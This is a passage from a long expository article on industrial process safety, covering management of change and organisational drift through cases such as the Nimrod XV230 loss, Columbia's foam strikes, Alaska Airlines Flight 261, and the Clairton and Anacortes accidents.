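The Nimrod is a less clear example than the tank because its three modifications were not each harmless. Haddon-Cave counted the original duct as a design flaw, and a careful reviewer in 1969 probably should not have accepted a hot pipe at the bottom of a bay where fuel could pool. The first modification created a modest hazard, the second kept the duct hot for longer, and the third gave fuel a new way to reach it. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) traced the loss through seven steps over 30 years, and poor design and modification was only the first. The others included the aircraft's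 age, its heavy use in war zones, and budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry.

Another step was the history of fuel leaks. The fourfold rise mentioned earlier counts leaks per year, without adjusting for how much the aircraft flew. The Journal of Petroleum Technology gives the rate as 0.5 leaks per thousand flying hours in 1980 and 3.5 in 2000, a sevenfold rise. The two figures cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable, but the rate is closer to what a risk calculation needs. It corresponds to the first factor in the tank example, and nobody had redone the multiplication as it rose.

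Nobody could redo it without a record of the trend. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the Review's chapter on the ministry's organisation, criticises management for lacking that record and for failing to analyse past failures of hot-air ducts. One such duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

The attitude to leaks also resembles the pair of approvals that each relied on the other's safeguard. People across the military believed that the way to prevent fires was to eliminate ignition sources, and they tolerated many leaks. That policy is defensible on an aircraft with no exposed ignition source near the fuel, but the Nimrod's duct was one. The duct was tolerable only while fuel stayed away from it.

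### The safety case that missed it

The ministry had the whole aircraft examined before the accident. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems (the successor to British Aerospace) and the ministry's Nimrod team drew up a safety case, a document setting out the evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work cost £400,000, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology.

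Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to the summary that Parallel Project Training reproduces. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The risk of a fire at the duct was among them. The ministry's team later rated that risk "tolerable", and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

Haddon-Cave thought the exercise had been undermined from the start by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The absence of this kind of fire in that time is evidence of safety, but much of it came from an aircraft that leaked less and seldom refuelled in the air. Every modification makes the earlier record a little less relevant. People who relied on that record were in effect using a frozen baseline, though they hadn't chosen to.

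### Would a competent reviewer notice?

One objection is that this argument underestimates engineers, who use judgment as well as formulas. An experienced engineer remembers last year's changes, asks why a filling rate has gone up again, and would object to wiring an alarm to the same sensor as the trip. A HAZOP team with both devices on the drawing should see the shared sensor at once. On this view, accumulated changes become unsafe mostly because of poor reviewing.

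The loss of Nimrod XV230 partly supports this objection. Haddon-Cave concluded that if the people who prepared the safety case had worked with proper skill and care, they would have identified the danger and the RAF would not have lost the aircraft. But a safety case is supposed to cover the whole aircraft. An engineer reviewing a cooling pack in 1979 could not have been expected to foresee a refuelling system that British Aerospace would install ten years later. The engineers who reviewed the refuelling system had a much better chance of recognising the danger, since the duct and the cooling pack were already there.

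In the mid-1980s, flight tests of a sister aircraft, the Nimrod AEW3, had already identified the risk of vented fuel reaching the hot pipe, FlightGlobal reported. British Aerospace, which was developing the AEW3, fitted the permanent refuelling system to XV230's fleet a few years later. The testers were evidently competent, but the RAF confirmed that nobody had taken corrective action on that fleet, and described this as "particularly disturbing".

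For the tank with four changes, even a skilled reviewer cannot tell from the original study and one proposal that the other three changes have happened. A long-serving engineer might remember them, but then the safeguard depends on that person's memory and is lost when they leave.

A review of a whole plant does not always succeed either. According to Gyenes, the refinery that had a fire in 2000 had revised its safety report in 1997–98 and concluded that the unit's controls were adequate to prevent a major accident. By then, the badly fitted and poorly supported pipe had been in place for years, and the unit was starting and stopping more often than it used to. In the two years before the fire, staff did not report or investigate incidents of vibration in one of the pipes, and even competent authors could not have included problems that nobody had told them about.

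The objection is right about some of these failures, if the reviewers have the right information. For the four changes to the tank, the fourth reviewer would need the current value of every factor, the fixed limit and the remaining margin. The current values should come from the plant's own records, such as how often the gauge sticks or how many trips fail their tests, and must be precise enough to show a doubling. A list of all changes since the last full study would help the reviewer find outdated values.

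In the shared sensor case, a list of changes is less useful than a drawing of what each safeguard depends on, including its power supply and the people who operate and maintain it. The Nimrod's reviewers also needed to know what else was in the bay and where fuel would go if a relief valve opened in flight. A diagram of the fuel system alone would not have shown this, because the fuel left the system and re-entered the aircraft through its skin.

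To catch the two approvals that relied on each other, reviewers would need to see proposals that are still open or awaiting installation, along with the safeguards each approval relies on. If a site indexed its MOC files by those safeguards, a proposal to test the trip less often would bring up every file whose author had argued that the trip would catch the problem.

This would be too much paperwork for every replacement pump. A site could reasonably do it only for the hazards with the least margin left, but it would first have to do the full calculation once for every hazard to find out which those are.

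## Why organisations drift toward danger: Rasmussen's model and its successors

In the tank example, all four changes made an overflow more likely. If changes to a plant improved safety as often as they reduced it, many would cancel out, and a site that never added them up might stay about as safe as it started. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gave a reason to expect most changes to reduce safety. Most later work on drift starts from this paper. Drift is the gradual movement of an organisation's normal practice toward conditions in which an accident is likely.

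### A space with three boundaries

Instructions never settle every detail of a job. A worker who meets the production target can still choose the order of the tasks, how long to spend on each and which checks to hurry on a busy day. Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing the work as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails economically, and beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept. Beyond the third, performance is no longer functionally acceptable, and an accident may follow if nobody can reverse the crossing.

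People constantly move about in this space because conditions vary daily and they experiment. Rasmussen compared this to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Two pressures give this movement a direction. Managers push for lower costs, which moves practice away from economic failure, and workers find easier ways to work, which moves it away from excessive workload. Both pressures tend to move practice toward the third boundary.

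The movement is hard to see at first because it is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a crew makes 100 small changes of equal size to its work, and 55 reduce safety while 45 improve it. The crew ends up 10 steps closer to the boundary, which could easily happen by chance. After 1,000 changes in the same proportion, it is 100 steps closer, about three times as far as chance alone would typically take it.

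Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The ship was less stable because a shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely sent overweight loads, and passenger managers let too many people board. Operations managers had moved the ship to the Zeebrugge route and were pressing for quick departures, which affected how the crew docked and worked. The people making these decisions were in different departments and firms. Each was trying to save time or money, and none could see how all the decisions combined.

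Rasmussen put Flixborough in the same category, though it fits less well. The managers certainly wanted a quick restart, but the bypass was a single abrupt modification, so pressure to save time can cause an accident without gradual migration.

### Why safeguards hide the movement

Hazardous sites rely on defence in depth, or several safeguards against the same accident. Rasmussen pointed out that weakening one of them has no visible effect. Even after its four changes, the tank would overflow only once in 62,500 years on average, so nobody working there could learn from experience that the risk had risen sixteenfold. The savings from testing the trips half as often, however, would appear in the first year's budget.

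Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on what other people have done to the other safeguards. In the earlier example, an engineer relied on the alarm while a manager relied on the trip. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to degenerate systematically under cost pressure. Eventually an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour sets off an accident. If that person had acted differently, something else would probably have set it off later, so Rasmussen thought that removing only the immediate trigger achieves little.

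An organisation that can't see the real boundary has to estimate it. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), which applied the model to hospitals, added a "marginal" boundary that the organisation draws some distance inside the real one. If practice crosses this line and nothing bad happens, staff may count it as a near miss and pull back, or decide that the line was too cautious and move it outward. Richard Cook explained in a lecture, summarised by the software engineer Marc Brooker (2014), that repeated success makes a margin look needlessly conservative.

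### What Rasmussen proposed

Rasmussen expected people to use up much of any extra safety margin. Studies of anti-lock brakes had found that drivers compensated for them. Widening the margin can make a system more dangerous if the redesign also makes loss of control more sudden or leaves less room to recover. Safety campaigns push against the other two pressures, but only while someone keeps them going.

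Rasmussen preferred to identify the boundaries of safe operation, show them to the people doing the work, and let those people practise near them. This might also be more efficient, because working close to a known limit may be safer than relying on a large margin that shrinks unpredictably. At the tank, anyone proposing a change would be able to see that the overflow frequency was already 8, against a limit of 10.

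For industrial plants with well-understood hazards, the risk analysis can supply much of this information. Rasmussen argued that once the authorities accept a plant based on its predicted risk, the assumptions behind the prediction become specifications for running the plant, and staff should check them against operating data. Engineering limits on pressure or temperature are the most familiar visible boundaries. Rasmussen admitted that finding the boundaries for less structured work was still a research problem.

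Rasmussen and Svedung's *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (2000) developed this into a form of feedback control. Managers set a target level of safety, observe the actual level, which is the difficult part, and correct any difference without waiting for an accident to reveal it.

### Foam on the space shuttle

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and coined the term "normalization of deviance" for how people come to accept departures from a standard because nothing bad has followed. According to Security Decision Science's *Normalization of Deviance*, NASA knew that the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, were eroding in flight, but it accepted the erosion as the new baseline because earlier flights had survived it.

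Vaughan's idea fills a gap in Rasmussen's model, which explains the pressure on people to move toward the boundary but explains less fully why they still believe they are on the safe side. In Vaughan's account, people can move toward the boundary without knowingly trading safety for money, because they look at the evidence from each flight and honestly conclude that the problem is tolerable.

Foam strikes on the shuttle followed the same course. NASA's original requirements did not allow the external fuel tank to shed debris that could damage the orbiter, the part that carried the crew, but the tank's insulating foam came off from the first flight onward. After the orbiter Columbia was lost in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the tank had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which images existed. Most pieces did minor damage to the heat-resistant tiles,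 which technicians repaired before the next flight, and NASA came to treat foam loss as a maintenance job instead of a safety concern.

Some pieces were much larger and came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near where the tank was attached to the orbiter's nose. The board counted seven flights that had lost ramp foam, nearly a tenth of those with a usable view of the ramp. On the seventh, which launched on 16 January 2003, a piece hit Columbia's left wing after about 82 seconds and made a hole in it. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry on 1 February, and the orbiter broke up, killing the crew of seven. Writing before the board reported, Cooke (2003) drew the parallel with Challenger in *Learning from Incidents*, since debris had damaged the tiles many times and NASA had not dealt effectively with the warnings.

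The board also found that NASA had not adequately analysed trends in foam losses, which had hampered its decisions about them. Two of the seven ramp losses were discovered only after the accident, when the board had NASA re-examine old images. In October 2002, two launches before Columbia's last, ramp foam had struck one of the boosters. Managers asked for an analysis of the cause but let flights continue, and the deadline for the analysis slipped to after Columbia's planned landing.

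Counting the losses would have shown how little the successful flights proved. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each loss of ramp foam had a one in four chance of destroying the shuttle. The chance of surviving the six earlier losses would then be:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.18

Managers knew of only four of those six. If the risk per loss were one in four, the chance of surviving four would be about 0.32, so a record that good could quite easily arise even with a risk that high. The true risk was probably lower, but managers could not have learned that from the flight record.

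Columbia also shows a limit of Rasmussen's preferred remedy, which is to make boundaries visible. The debris requirement was written down before the first flight, and foam loss violated it on most missions. Engineers could see the foam and the dents, but that did not help once people had stopped treating a violation as a reason to act.

### Snook, Dekker and Leveson

Scott Snook developed the idea of practical drift from a 1994 accident in which American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* contrasts Snook's explanation with Rasmussen's. In Snook's version, local units adapt central rules to their own circumstances until their practice no longer matches the design that was supposed to coordinate them. This can happen with little pressure to cut costs, and it can go unnoticed for a long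 time because each unit's habits work well until it has to depend on another unit that still seems to be following the rules.

Sidney Dekker, a human factors researcher, used the term "drift into failure". His paper *Why we need new accident models* examines the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 that went down off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A motor-driven screw called the jackscrew turned inside a nut to tilt the horizontal part of the tail. Without enough grease, the nut's thread wore away and eventually failed. The time between lubrications had been growing for years.

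| Date | What changed | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | The manufacturer makes its original recommendation | 300–350 |
| 1985 | The airline lubricates at every second "B check", a package of routine maintenance | 700 |
| 1987 | B checks move from every 350 hours to every 500 | 1,000 |
| 1988 | B checks end, and lubrication moves to every eighth "A check" | 1,000 |
| 1991 | A checks move from every 125 hours to every 150 | 1,200 |
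| 1994 | A checks move to every 200 hours | 1,600 |
| 1996 | Lubrication gets its own schedule of every eight months, with no limit on hours | About 2,550 |

From 1985 onward, no single step lengthened the interval by more than 60%, but together the steps more than tripled it. In 1987, 1991 and 1994, the interval grew because the airline scheduled a whole package of checks less often. Anyone reviewing the spacing of A checks would have had to remember that the package included the jackscrew. These steps were close to what this field calls accumulated approved changes. Dekker writes that the airline broke no rules, and committees including the manufacturer and the regulator had shaped the maintenance standards.

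The airline also measured the play between the nut and the screw, which shows how worn the thread is. The interval for that check rose from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550 over the same period. In 1997 the play on the accident aircraft was at the 0.040-inch limit. After several shift changes and a lower second measurement, the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing the parts. It did not require mechanics to record or track the measurements, so nobody could see how fast the thread was wearing.

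Dekker stresses that each extension was only a small departure from the previous norm. This is a slight exaggeration, since the first extension of the wear check doubled the interval to 5,000 hours, past the manufacturer's recommended 3,600. His point about incident reports is stronger. In the early 1980s, missing a wear check at 2,500 hours might have counted as an incident. By 1996 the approved schedule no longer required a check at that point, so mechanics had no reason to report missing it. They also often greased the screw at night, through openings barely big enough for one hand, and had no reason to report this because they always did it that way.

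From this, Dekker concludes that the usual language of accident investigation, such as failed parts and holes in layers of defence, can describe the result of drift but not the process. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more optimistic about engineering methods. Leveson treats safety as enforcing constraints, such as keeping enough thread on the nut, and looks for the people, rules and feedback that should enforce each one. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Leveson teaches that migration toward higher risk is predictable, and that organisations can prevent it through design or detect it through leading indicators, which are measurements that change before an accident happens. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* credits Rasmussen with the theory of migration, but notes that Rasmussen's model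 of accidents still relied on chains of events, which Leveson's approach moves away from.

Dekker's own case supports Leveson on this point. Mechanics were already measuring the wear on the thread, which was a leading indicator, and a graph of their results would have given the airline a chance to notice the problem early. But an indicator is useful only if people keep treating it as a warning, and Vaughan's work suggests they may stop doing so.

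### Simulating the drift

In 2021 Morrison and Wears published a system dynamics model of Rasmussen's idea in the journal *Cognition, Technology and Work*. System dynamics simulates feedback, in which each quantity changes others that eventually change it in return. As Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) describe the model in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*, the organisation has an operating point on a vertical scale, where higher means safer. Safety pressure pushes the point up and efficiency pressure pushes it down. Morrison and Wears combined the economic and workload boundaries into one, and included "excursions", which are temporary dips toward the accident boundary.

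The pressures for safety and efficiency would tend to balance if left alone, but the organisation drifts because of what it learns. When its operating point crosses the marginal boundary without an accident, safety pressure rises briefly, but the organisation also lowers the boundary. The operating point now looks comfortably far from danger, so safety pressure weakens and the point moves lower. People also come to expect the efficiency that the lower position made possible, and push for more. In a variety of scenarios, the simulated organisation moved close to the accident boundary, much as Rasmussen had described.

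One policy that follows fairly directly from these loops is to stop an uneventful excursion from resetting the marginal boundary. Nizar and colleagues tested another, giving managers fuller information about shortcuts, in their own extended version of the model, which simulates a shipping company. They separated workload from efficiency and compared managers ashore who saw only some of the crew's shortcuts with managers who saw all of them. Over 100 simulated runs of 15 years each, the poorly informed company averaged 13.1 accidents and the well-informed one 7.8, about 40% fewer.

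But better information did not stop the drift. The well-informed company averaged 0.26 accidents in the first year but 0.52 a year over the full 15 years, and the poorly informed company's rate also roughly doubled. The 41% is not a forecast for real ships, because the researchers chose the variables and their values on theoretical grounds and used no data from shipping companies. The simulations show that Rasmussen's explanation is coherent and could produce drift, but they don't show whether real organisations behave this way.

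### Drift in hindsight

An investigator who looks for drift after an accident will nearly always find some. Rasmussen observed that people almost never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike by following them exactly, so the same departures must exist at thousands of sites that never have an accident. A theory based only on accidents gives no measure of how many extended maintenance intervals ended harmlessly. If only an accident reveals where the boundary was, then saying that an organisation "drifted over the boundary" adds little to saying that it had an accident. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), supporters of normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in certain kinds of system, considered the idea useful only in hindsight.

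Local adaptation also keeps most work going safely. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, based his Safety-II approach on this, studying how people's everyday adjustments make things go right. Rasmussen and Svedung likewise called people an important safety resource. Longer maintenance intervals save money and keep aircraft available, and some original intervals are too cautious. Alaska had been checking for wear more often than the manufacturer recommended, so relaxing that schedule was reasonable up to a point. A manager who treated every adaptation as drift would block many useful improvements. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) argues that Safety-II is flawed and proposes a systems approach instead, but it is hard to dispute that adaptation helps keep most work safe.

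Snook developed practical drift with the hindsight criticism in mind, although that work also started from an accident. A more convincing reply is that people can compare current practice with a written requirement at any time. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) defines practical drift by this comparison, using the example of an automated system that steers an aircraft on a runway. The system's safety case includes requirements for when the automation must disengage and how far the aircraft may stray from the centre line. If operators relax these requirements to get more aircraft through, they have departed from the safety case, even if nothing has gone wrong.

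A comparison of this kind shows how far practice has moved, but not how much margin remains. In 1996, anyone with the old maintenance schedules could have seen that the lubrication interval had grown more than sevenfold since the 1960s. They would not have known at what interval the thread would fail, but the increase alone would have been reason enough to ask an engineer. Drift may be harder to measure in software. Krasnovsky (2026) points out in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* that many useful signals are shares of a total, so when one rises another must fall, and ordinary methods can mistake a safe trade-off for growing risk. The software's structure also changes so often that a monitoring model can be out of date before any rare failure occurs.

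The best empirical evidence on drift comes from nuclear power. Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, reviewed several studies of American plants, using what the regulator calls "significant events" as a sign of drift. These include unexpected plant responses, degraded safety equipment and unplanned releases of radioactivity. Across 74 plants between 1980 and 1985, low profitability tended to precede more of these events, as the cost gradient would predict. The sample was small for the number of variables, and Marcus and Nichols advise caution.

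Marcus and Nichols also found evidence that drift can be reversed. Plants with more events received more citations for violations, and regulatory warnings led to higher spending. Between 1985 and 1989, plants on the regulator's watch list raised their spending on operations and maintenance by 77%, compared with 36% at other plants. An organisation that approaches the boundary may therefore have an accident, settle closer to the boundary, return to its old position or end up safer than before. They found no single measure that rises steadily as an organisation nears the boundary, and think managers have to weigh several imperfect ones.

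This evidence avoids part of the hindsight problem because the researchers did not start from plants that had suffered a disaster. It is still only a correlation. A badly built plant would probably earn less and have more equipment trouble whether or not its staff cut corners. The low profits came first, but that does not rule out this explanation.

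## Changes that never reach a review

The airline that extended its lubrication intervals left schedules and committee decisions that investigators could read. Many changes at hazardous sites leave no such record because nobody starts a review. Laughland (2018), in *Practical experience with Management of Change*, searched eMARS, the European Commission's database of major accidents, for cases connected with MOC. Only four of 891 reports from 1979 to August 2017 explicitly mentioned MOC. Laughland found such a low count hard to believe and thought the reports were generally poor. According to Laughland, none of the four sites had used MOC, though the case summaries confirm this for only three.

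OSHA's inspectors found something similar at American refineries between 2007 and 2011. They issued 92 citations under the MOC paragraph, 39 of them for failing to establish or implement an MOC procedure. These figures count violations, so they don't show how many changes went unreviewed.

### Why nobody sees a change

Some people evade MOC knowingly, but in many published examples nobody thought there was a change to review.

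An improvement is easy to mistake for a replacement in kind. In an example from ABS Group's *Change Identification Issue*, maintenance staff fitted a stiffer, longer-lasting gasket to a line carrying sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas. The gasket did not seal at the usual bolt tightness, and gas escaped. The site's procedure defined replacement in kind as "similar or better" materials, and the staff thought this gasket was better. *Common Failures in Management of Change* (Clarke, 2019), which draws on nearly 25 years of plant visits for insurers, describes a site that swapped a pump for a different type without thinking the change worth a management-of-change review.

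Maintenance work escapes review because people see it as restoring the plant. ABS Group's *Change Control Issue* describes a flare, the stack that burns off waste gas, which needed modifying after an instrument failed. The maintenance staff did recognise this as a change, but nobody assessed it beforehand, and the flare's instruments were out of action for 11 hours. Other maintenance changes leave the plant looking the same. OSHA's training material gives the examples of a longer interval between inspections and a different lubricant in a compressor. Clarke would also put overdue inspections through a review. Inspections usually run late because production cannot spare the equipment, and people hardly think of postponing a job as a change.

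Purchasing staff can change a process by changing what they buy. At another of ABS Group's sites, they switched to a cheaper supplier whose feed material was twice as concentrated, which ruined a batch of product. The material had the same name as before, so the MOC system did not treat it as a change. Contractors and installers can also change a process when a design does not fit. In a third example, installers had to reroute an instrument air line around a water pipe that was missing from the designer's drawings, and the new route had a low point where contaminants collected. The pipe may have been missing from the drawings because of an earlier unrecorded change, in which case one unreviewed change led to another.

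In Clarke's experience, most sites control alarm and trip settings fairly well but are less careful with integrity operating windows, the limits that protect equipment from long-term damage. An operator can often change these limits at the control panel after little more than a token referral. The new value may be safe that day but cause harm much later. For example, furnace tubes that run even slightly too hot can wear out far sooner than expected.

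When someone leaves, people notice the departure but overlook the duties that went with the job. *Keys to Avoid Making A Dog's Breakfast Out of Your MOC System* (Tew, Waugh and colleagues, 2014) describes a retirement at Irving Oil's refinery in New Brunswick, Canada. The retiree had been the emergency warden for one floor, and nobody reassigned the role. At a later drill, nobody did a head count on that floor, and some staff did not know where to assemble. Laughland finds that companies often leave staffing changes to the human resources department. Clarke cites the explosion at Exxon's Longford plant, after which investigators criticised the decision to move engineers to a head office about 200 km away.

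Workarounds and one-off deviations are harder still to recognise, because the equipment stays the same and only the way people use it changes.

### Clairton, 2025: a workaround becomes normal

The Clairton Coke Works, near Pittsburgh, is the largest coke plant in the Western Hemisphere. It bakes coal into coke for steelmaking and heats its ovens by burning some of the toxic, flammable gas that the coal gives off. On 11 August 2025, some of this gas exploded between two rows of ovens, killing two workers and injuring 11 other people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, published its findings in *Fatal Coke Oven Gas Explosion at U.S. Steel Clairton Coke Works* (2026).

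Before some maintenance jobs, workers have to close an isolation valve and clear the gas from the pipe beyond it. Residue from the gas built up where the valve's gates should seal, and the company had to delay or cancel the job when gas leaked past them. The written procedure for testing the valves allowed steam at up to 10 psi, but steam did not always remove the residue, so workers began washing it out with pressurised water as a workaround. They did this for at least three years, and one of them told the CSB that it had become "the status quo".

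On the day of the explosion, a supervisor decided to test an isolation valve before a job planned for the following week. The planning meeting for that job had not covered washing the valve, and none of the people who washed it had attended. A contractor, MPW, connected a pump truck to a port at the bottom of the valve, between its two gates. While the gates were up, the water could drain along the pipe. Closing them sealed the space between them, and the pump kept filling it. The valve dated from 1953, was rated for 50 psi and was made of cast iron, which is brittle. It split, and about 19 pounds of gas escaped before the explosion. The two workers who died were in or near control rooms less than 20 feet above the pipe.

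The CSB found that U.S. Steel had never written a procedure for washing valves, although its managers knew about and endorsed the practice. The company's procedure for isolating a row of ovens mentioned high-pressure washing but did not explain how to do it. Neither company had analysed the hazards of washing valves. MPW completed a job hazard analysis that day, but it covered the ordinary dangers of water jetting and omitted the risk of bursting the valve. The CSB concluded that a written procedure would have prevented the accident, and that a hazard analysis could have. In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report* (2026), board member Sylvia Johnson blamed "workers routinely performing a task incorrectly over a period of years", which is a little unfair to the workers because nobody had written down the correct way to do it.

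The CSB did not discuss MOC. It is not among the ten elements of process safety management that the CSB said U.S. Steel had handled inadequately, or in the OSHA citations that the CSB lists. This is surprising, because replacing low-pressure steam with pressurised water is a change of procedure, and an MOC review would have been the natural time to do the missing hazard analysis. The investigators may have seen the problem as a missing procedure, with nothing on paper to change. The practice also grew gradually, so there was no obvious day to start a review. The best opportunity was probably when somebody added a reference to washing to the isolation procedure.

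U.S. Steel and OSHA also disagree about whether the law required a review. U.S. Steel regarded its coke oven gas as exempt from OSHA's standard because the plant used it as fuel. The company relied on a letter that OSHA wrote in 1992 and withdrew in 2013, and the plant's process safety manager did not know about the withdrawal. OSHA has since cited the company under the standard, and U.S. Steel is contesting the citations.

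After the explosion, U.S. Steel replaced the broken valve with another made of cast iron, which the CSB calls an in-kind replacement. The company's own engineering documents specified carbon steel for a valve of that size in coke oven gas service. Its engineers said they treated the 1990s documents as guidelines and did not enforce them, and the main industry piping standard does not expressly forbid cast iron here. Requiring an identical part is usually stricter than OSHA's test, which is whether the replacement meets the design specification. But an identical valve could fail that test here, because the original may not have met the specification either.

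### Anacortes, 1998: a deviation that seemed to be a one-off

On 25 November 1998 a fire in a delayed coker killed six people at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The CSB described the accident in its safety bulletin *Management of Change* (2001). A delayed coker turns heavy, tar-like oil into lighter fuels and leaves solid coke in drums several storeys high. Operators normally inject steam into a full drum, which opens passages through the tarry mass, and then cool the drum with water before opening it.

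A storm had cut the power the day before, when one drum was only about 7% full. Steam returned about 12 hours later, but by then oil had solidified in the pipe and the operators could not inject steam by the usual route. They had no written procedure for a partly filled drum. In 1996, staff had cooled a partly filled drum with water, and a torrent of water, oil and coke poured out as they opened it. An internal team recommended writing a procedure, but nobody completed it.

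The supervisor remembered 1996 and told the night shift to add no water and let the drum cool by itself. The next morning, the supervisor and the operators discussed how to empty it, with no engineer present. The bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the outside of the drum read about 230°F, compared with 800°F for a typical full drum. They decided that the drum was safe to open after injecting some steam through a hose. As a precaution, they kept the number of people nearby to a minimum and had the workers who unbolted the drum wear breathing apparatus.

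Only the material next to the wall had cooled. The core was still hot enough to break down the oil, and when the workers lowered the bottom cover, hot vapour poured out and caught fire. A heat transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, but it had stood for less than two days. The people involved were cautious, but they had prepared for toxic fumes and a flood of tar. They could easily have seen the job as an awkward clean-up, since nobody was modifying the plant.

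The CSB argued that MOC should cover abnormal situations and deviations from standard operating conditions as well as planned changes. This requires written procedures with clear limits on conditions such as temperature, and staff trained to recognise when conditions are outside them. Managers should then bring together people with the right skills to examine the plan. The bulletin also quotes 1989 guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, which recommends a "variance procedure". Anyone planning to depart from normal practice would explain why, for how long and with what precautions, and would need approval from a suitably senior manager.

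This would have closed a gap. OSHA's guidance already counted going outside established limits as a change, but Equilon had no procedure for this situation and therefore no limits to exceed. The CSB also pointed out that nobody had to decide in a hurry.

A change can miss review even when experts have advised on the job. The bulletin's other case is an explosion at CONDEA Vista's detergent-chemical plant in Baltimore in October 1998, which injured four people. A chemist and an engineer had studied how to dissolve sludge that was blocking a reactor, and recommended adding a large amount of water quickly. After they went home, two supervisors agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam as well. The written instruction was only one line long, and the night shift applied the steam continuously. The steam reacted with the sludge. The chemist and engineer had also made mistakes, including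 relying on a misplaced temperature sensor, but they never had the chance to consider the steam.

### Finding unreviewed changes

The simplest remedy is to help people recognise a change. OSHA's *Detailed MOC Guidelines* recommends training staff with specific examples of changes and replacements in kind, so that they do not bypass MOC by accident. UKPIA's *Assessment Module 1* (2025), a self-assessment from the British oil industry, asks whether a site's MOC process covers every type of project, including minor modifications and demolition. This question carries more than twice the weight of the one on whether the paper trail is complete.

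Training would probably help with the gasket, but somebody still has to check what people do. Tew and colleagues recommend auditing maintenance orders and operators' logbooks every month for changes that nobody reviewed, which Irving had not yet begun to do. Garland's *Management of Change (MOC) Auditing System* describes audits at Eastman Chemical in which plant staff check separately whether people identified changes and whether they then followed the process. The separate check is useful because an audit that starts from the MOC files will miss any change that has no file.

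Figures on how many unreviewed changes these audits find are scarce. Suppose, for illustration, that a refinery completes 5,000 maintenance orders a quarter and 2% of them contain an unreviewed change. That makes 100, compared with the 500 or so MOCs that Irving's refinery generates in a quarter, so about one change in six would escape. A small audit could easily miss the problem. The chance that a random sample of 50 orders contains none of these changes is:

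0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

With 150 orders, the chance falls to about 5%.

Auditors can also walk along the pipes and compare them with the drawings. Clarke recommends doing this before starting up any modified equipment, but to find unreviewed changes, auditors must also check pipes that nobody is supposed to have modified. A mismatch may be an unreviewed change or just a drawing that is overdue for an update. The drawings are often poor, and OSHA's refinery inspectors issued 37 citations for missing or incorrect ones.

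A walk-down would not have revealed the valve washing at Clairton, because the equipment matched its usual layout. Interviews probably would have, because the workers described the practice openly to investigators. The insurer AXA XL's audit protocol includes field interviews as well as checks of documents and equipment. To check control settings, an auditor can compare the values in the control system with the approved list.

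### When there are too many reviews

All of these remedies create more work for reviewers, who may already have too much. Irving's 500 MOCs a quarter came to about eight every working day, and a few specialists had to review most of them. Tew and colleagues warn that this workload can cause backlogs and "rubber stamping". Some staff labelled changes as emergencies to get faster approval, and others avoided sending MOCs to reviewers who might object. The refinery was also closing some MOCs because people had made the change before anyone approved it.

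Clarke has seen sites create huge backlogs by requiring a HAZOP for every change, after which small changes went through with no scrutiny. When a system is too easy to use, people submit trivial requests, and some sites have hundreds or even thousands of open MOCs, many of which nobody intends to carry out. Laughland also hears staff complain about the number of signatures, and worries that they will take shortcuts.

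This evidence comes from consultants, an insurer and one refinery, and none of them measured whether a wider definition of change increases evasion. The mechanism is plausible, though, and the complaints are consistent, mostly about putting every change through the same demanding process. Laughland suggests a short form for minor changes, and Clarke prefers to choose the type of study using a points system based on the hazards involved. For urgent work at night, Clarke would allow a limited approval on the spot, followed by the normal process, usually within 24 hours. Otherwise, staff who need an absent plant manager's signature may avoid the system altogether.

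A short form is safe only if somebody sorts the changes correctly, so Olsen's warning that small modifications still need specialists applies here. Irving had a checklist for deciding which changes needed a formal risk assessment, but the people responsible often did not use it.

Widening MOC to cover operating practices may add less work than it seems. U.S. Steel needed one review of valve washing, which would have produced a procedure for every later wash. Equilon needed one procedure for partly filled drums and had two years to write it. Reviewing frequent adjustments to control settings is a bigger burden, so it makes more sense to agree on safe limits for them in advance and review only the changes that exceed those limits.

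If a site's specialists are already overloaded, recognising more changes will help less until the site trains more reviewers, as Irving planned to do. But even a poorly reviewed change leaves a record, which gives the next hazard analysis team a chance to find it.

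## Temporary changes and bypassed safeguards that become permanent

When a site reviews a temporary change, the record should include a removal date. If the change is still in place after that date, the site is relying on a review that considered a few weeks of operation, not several years.

### A change with an end date

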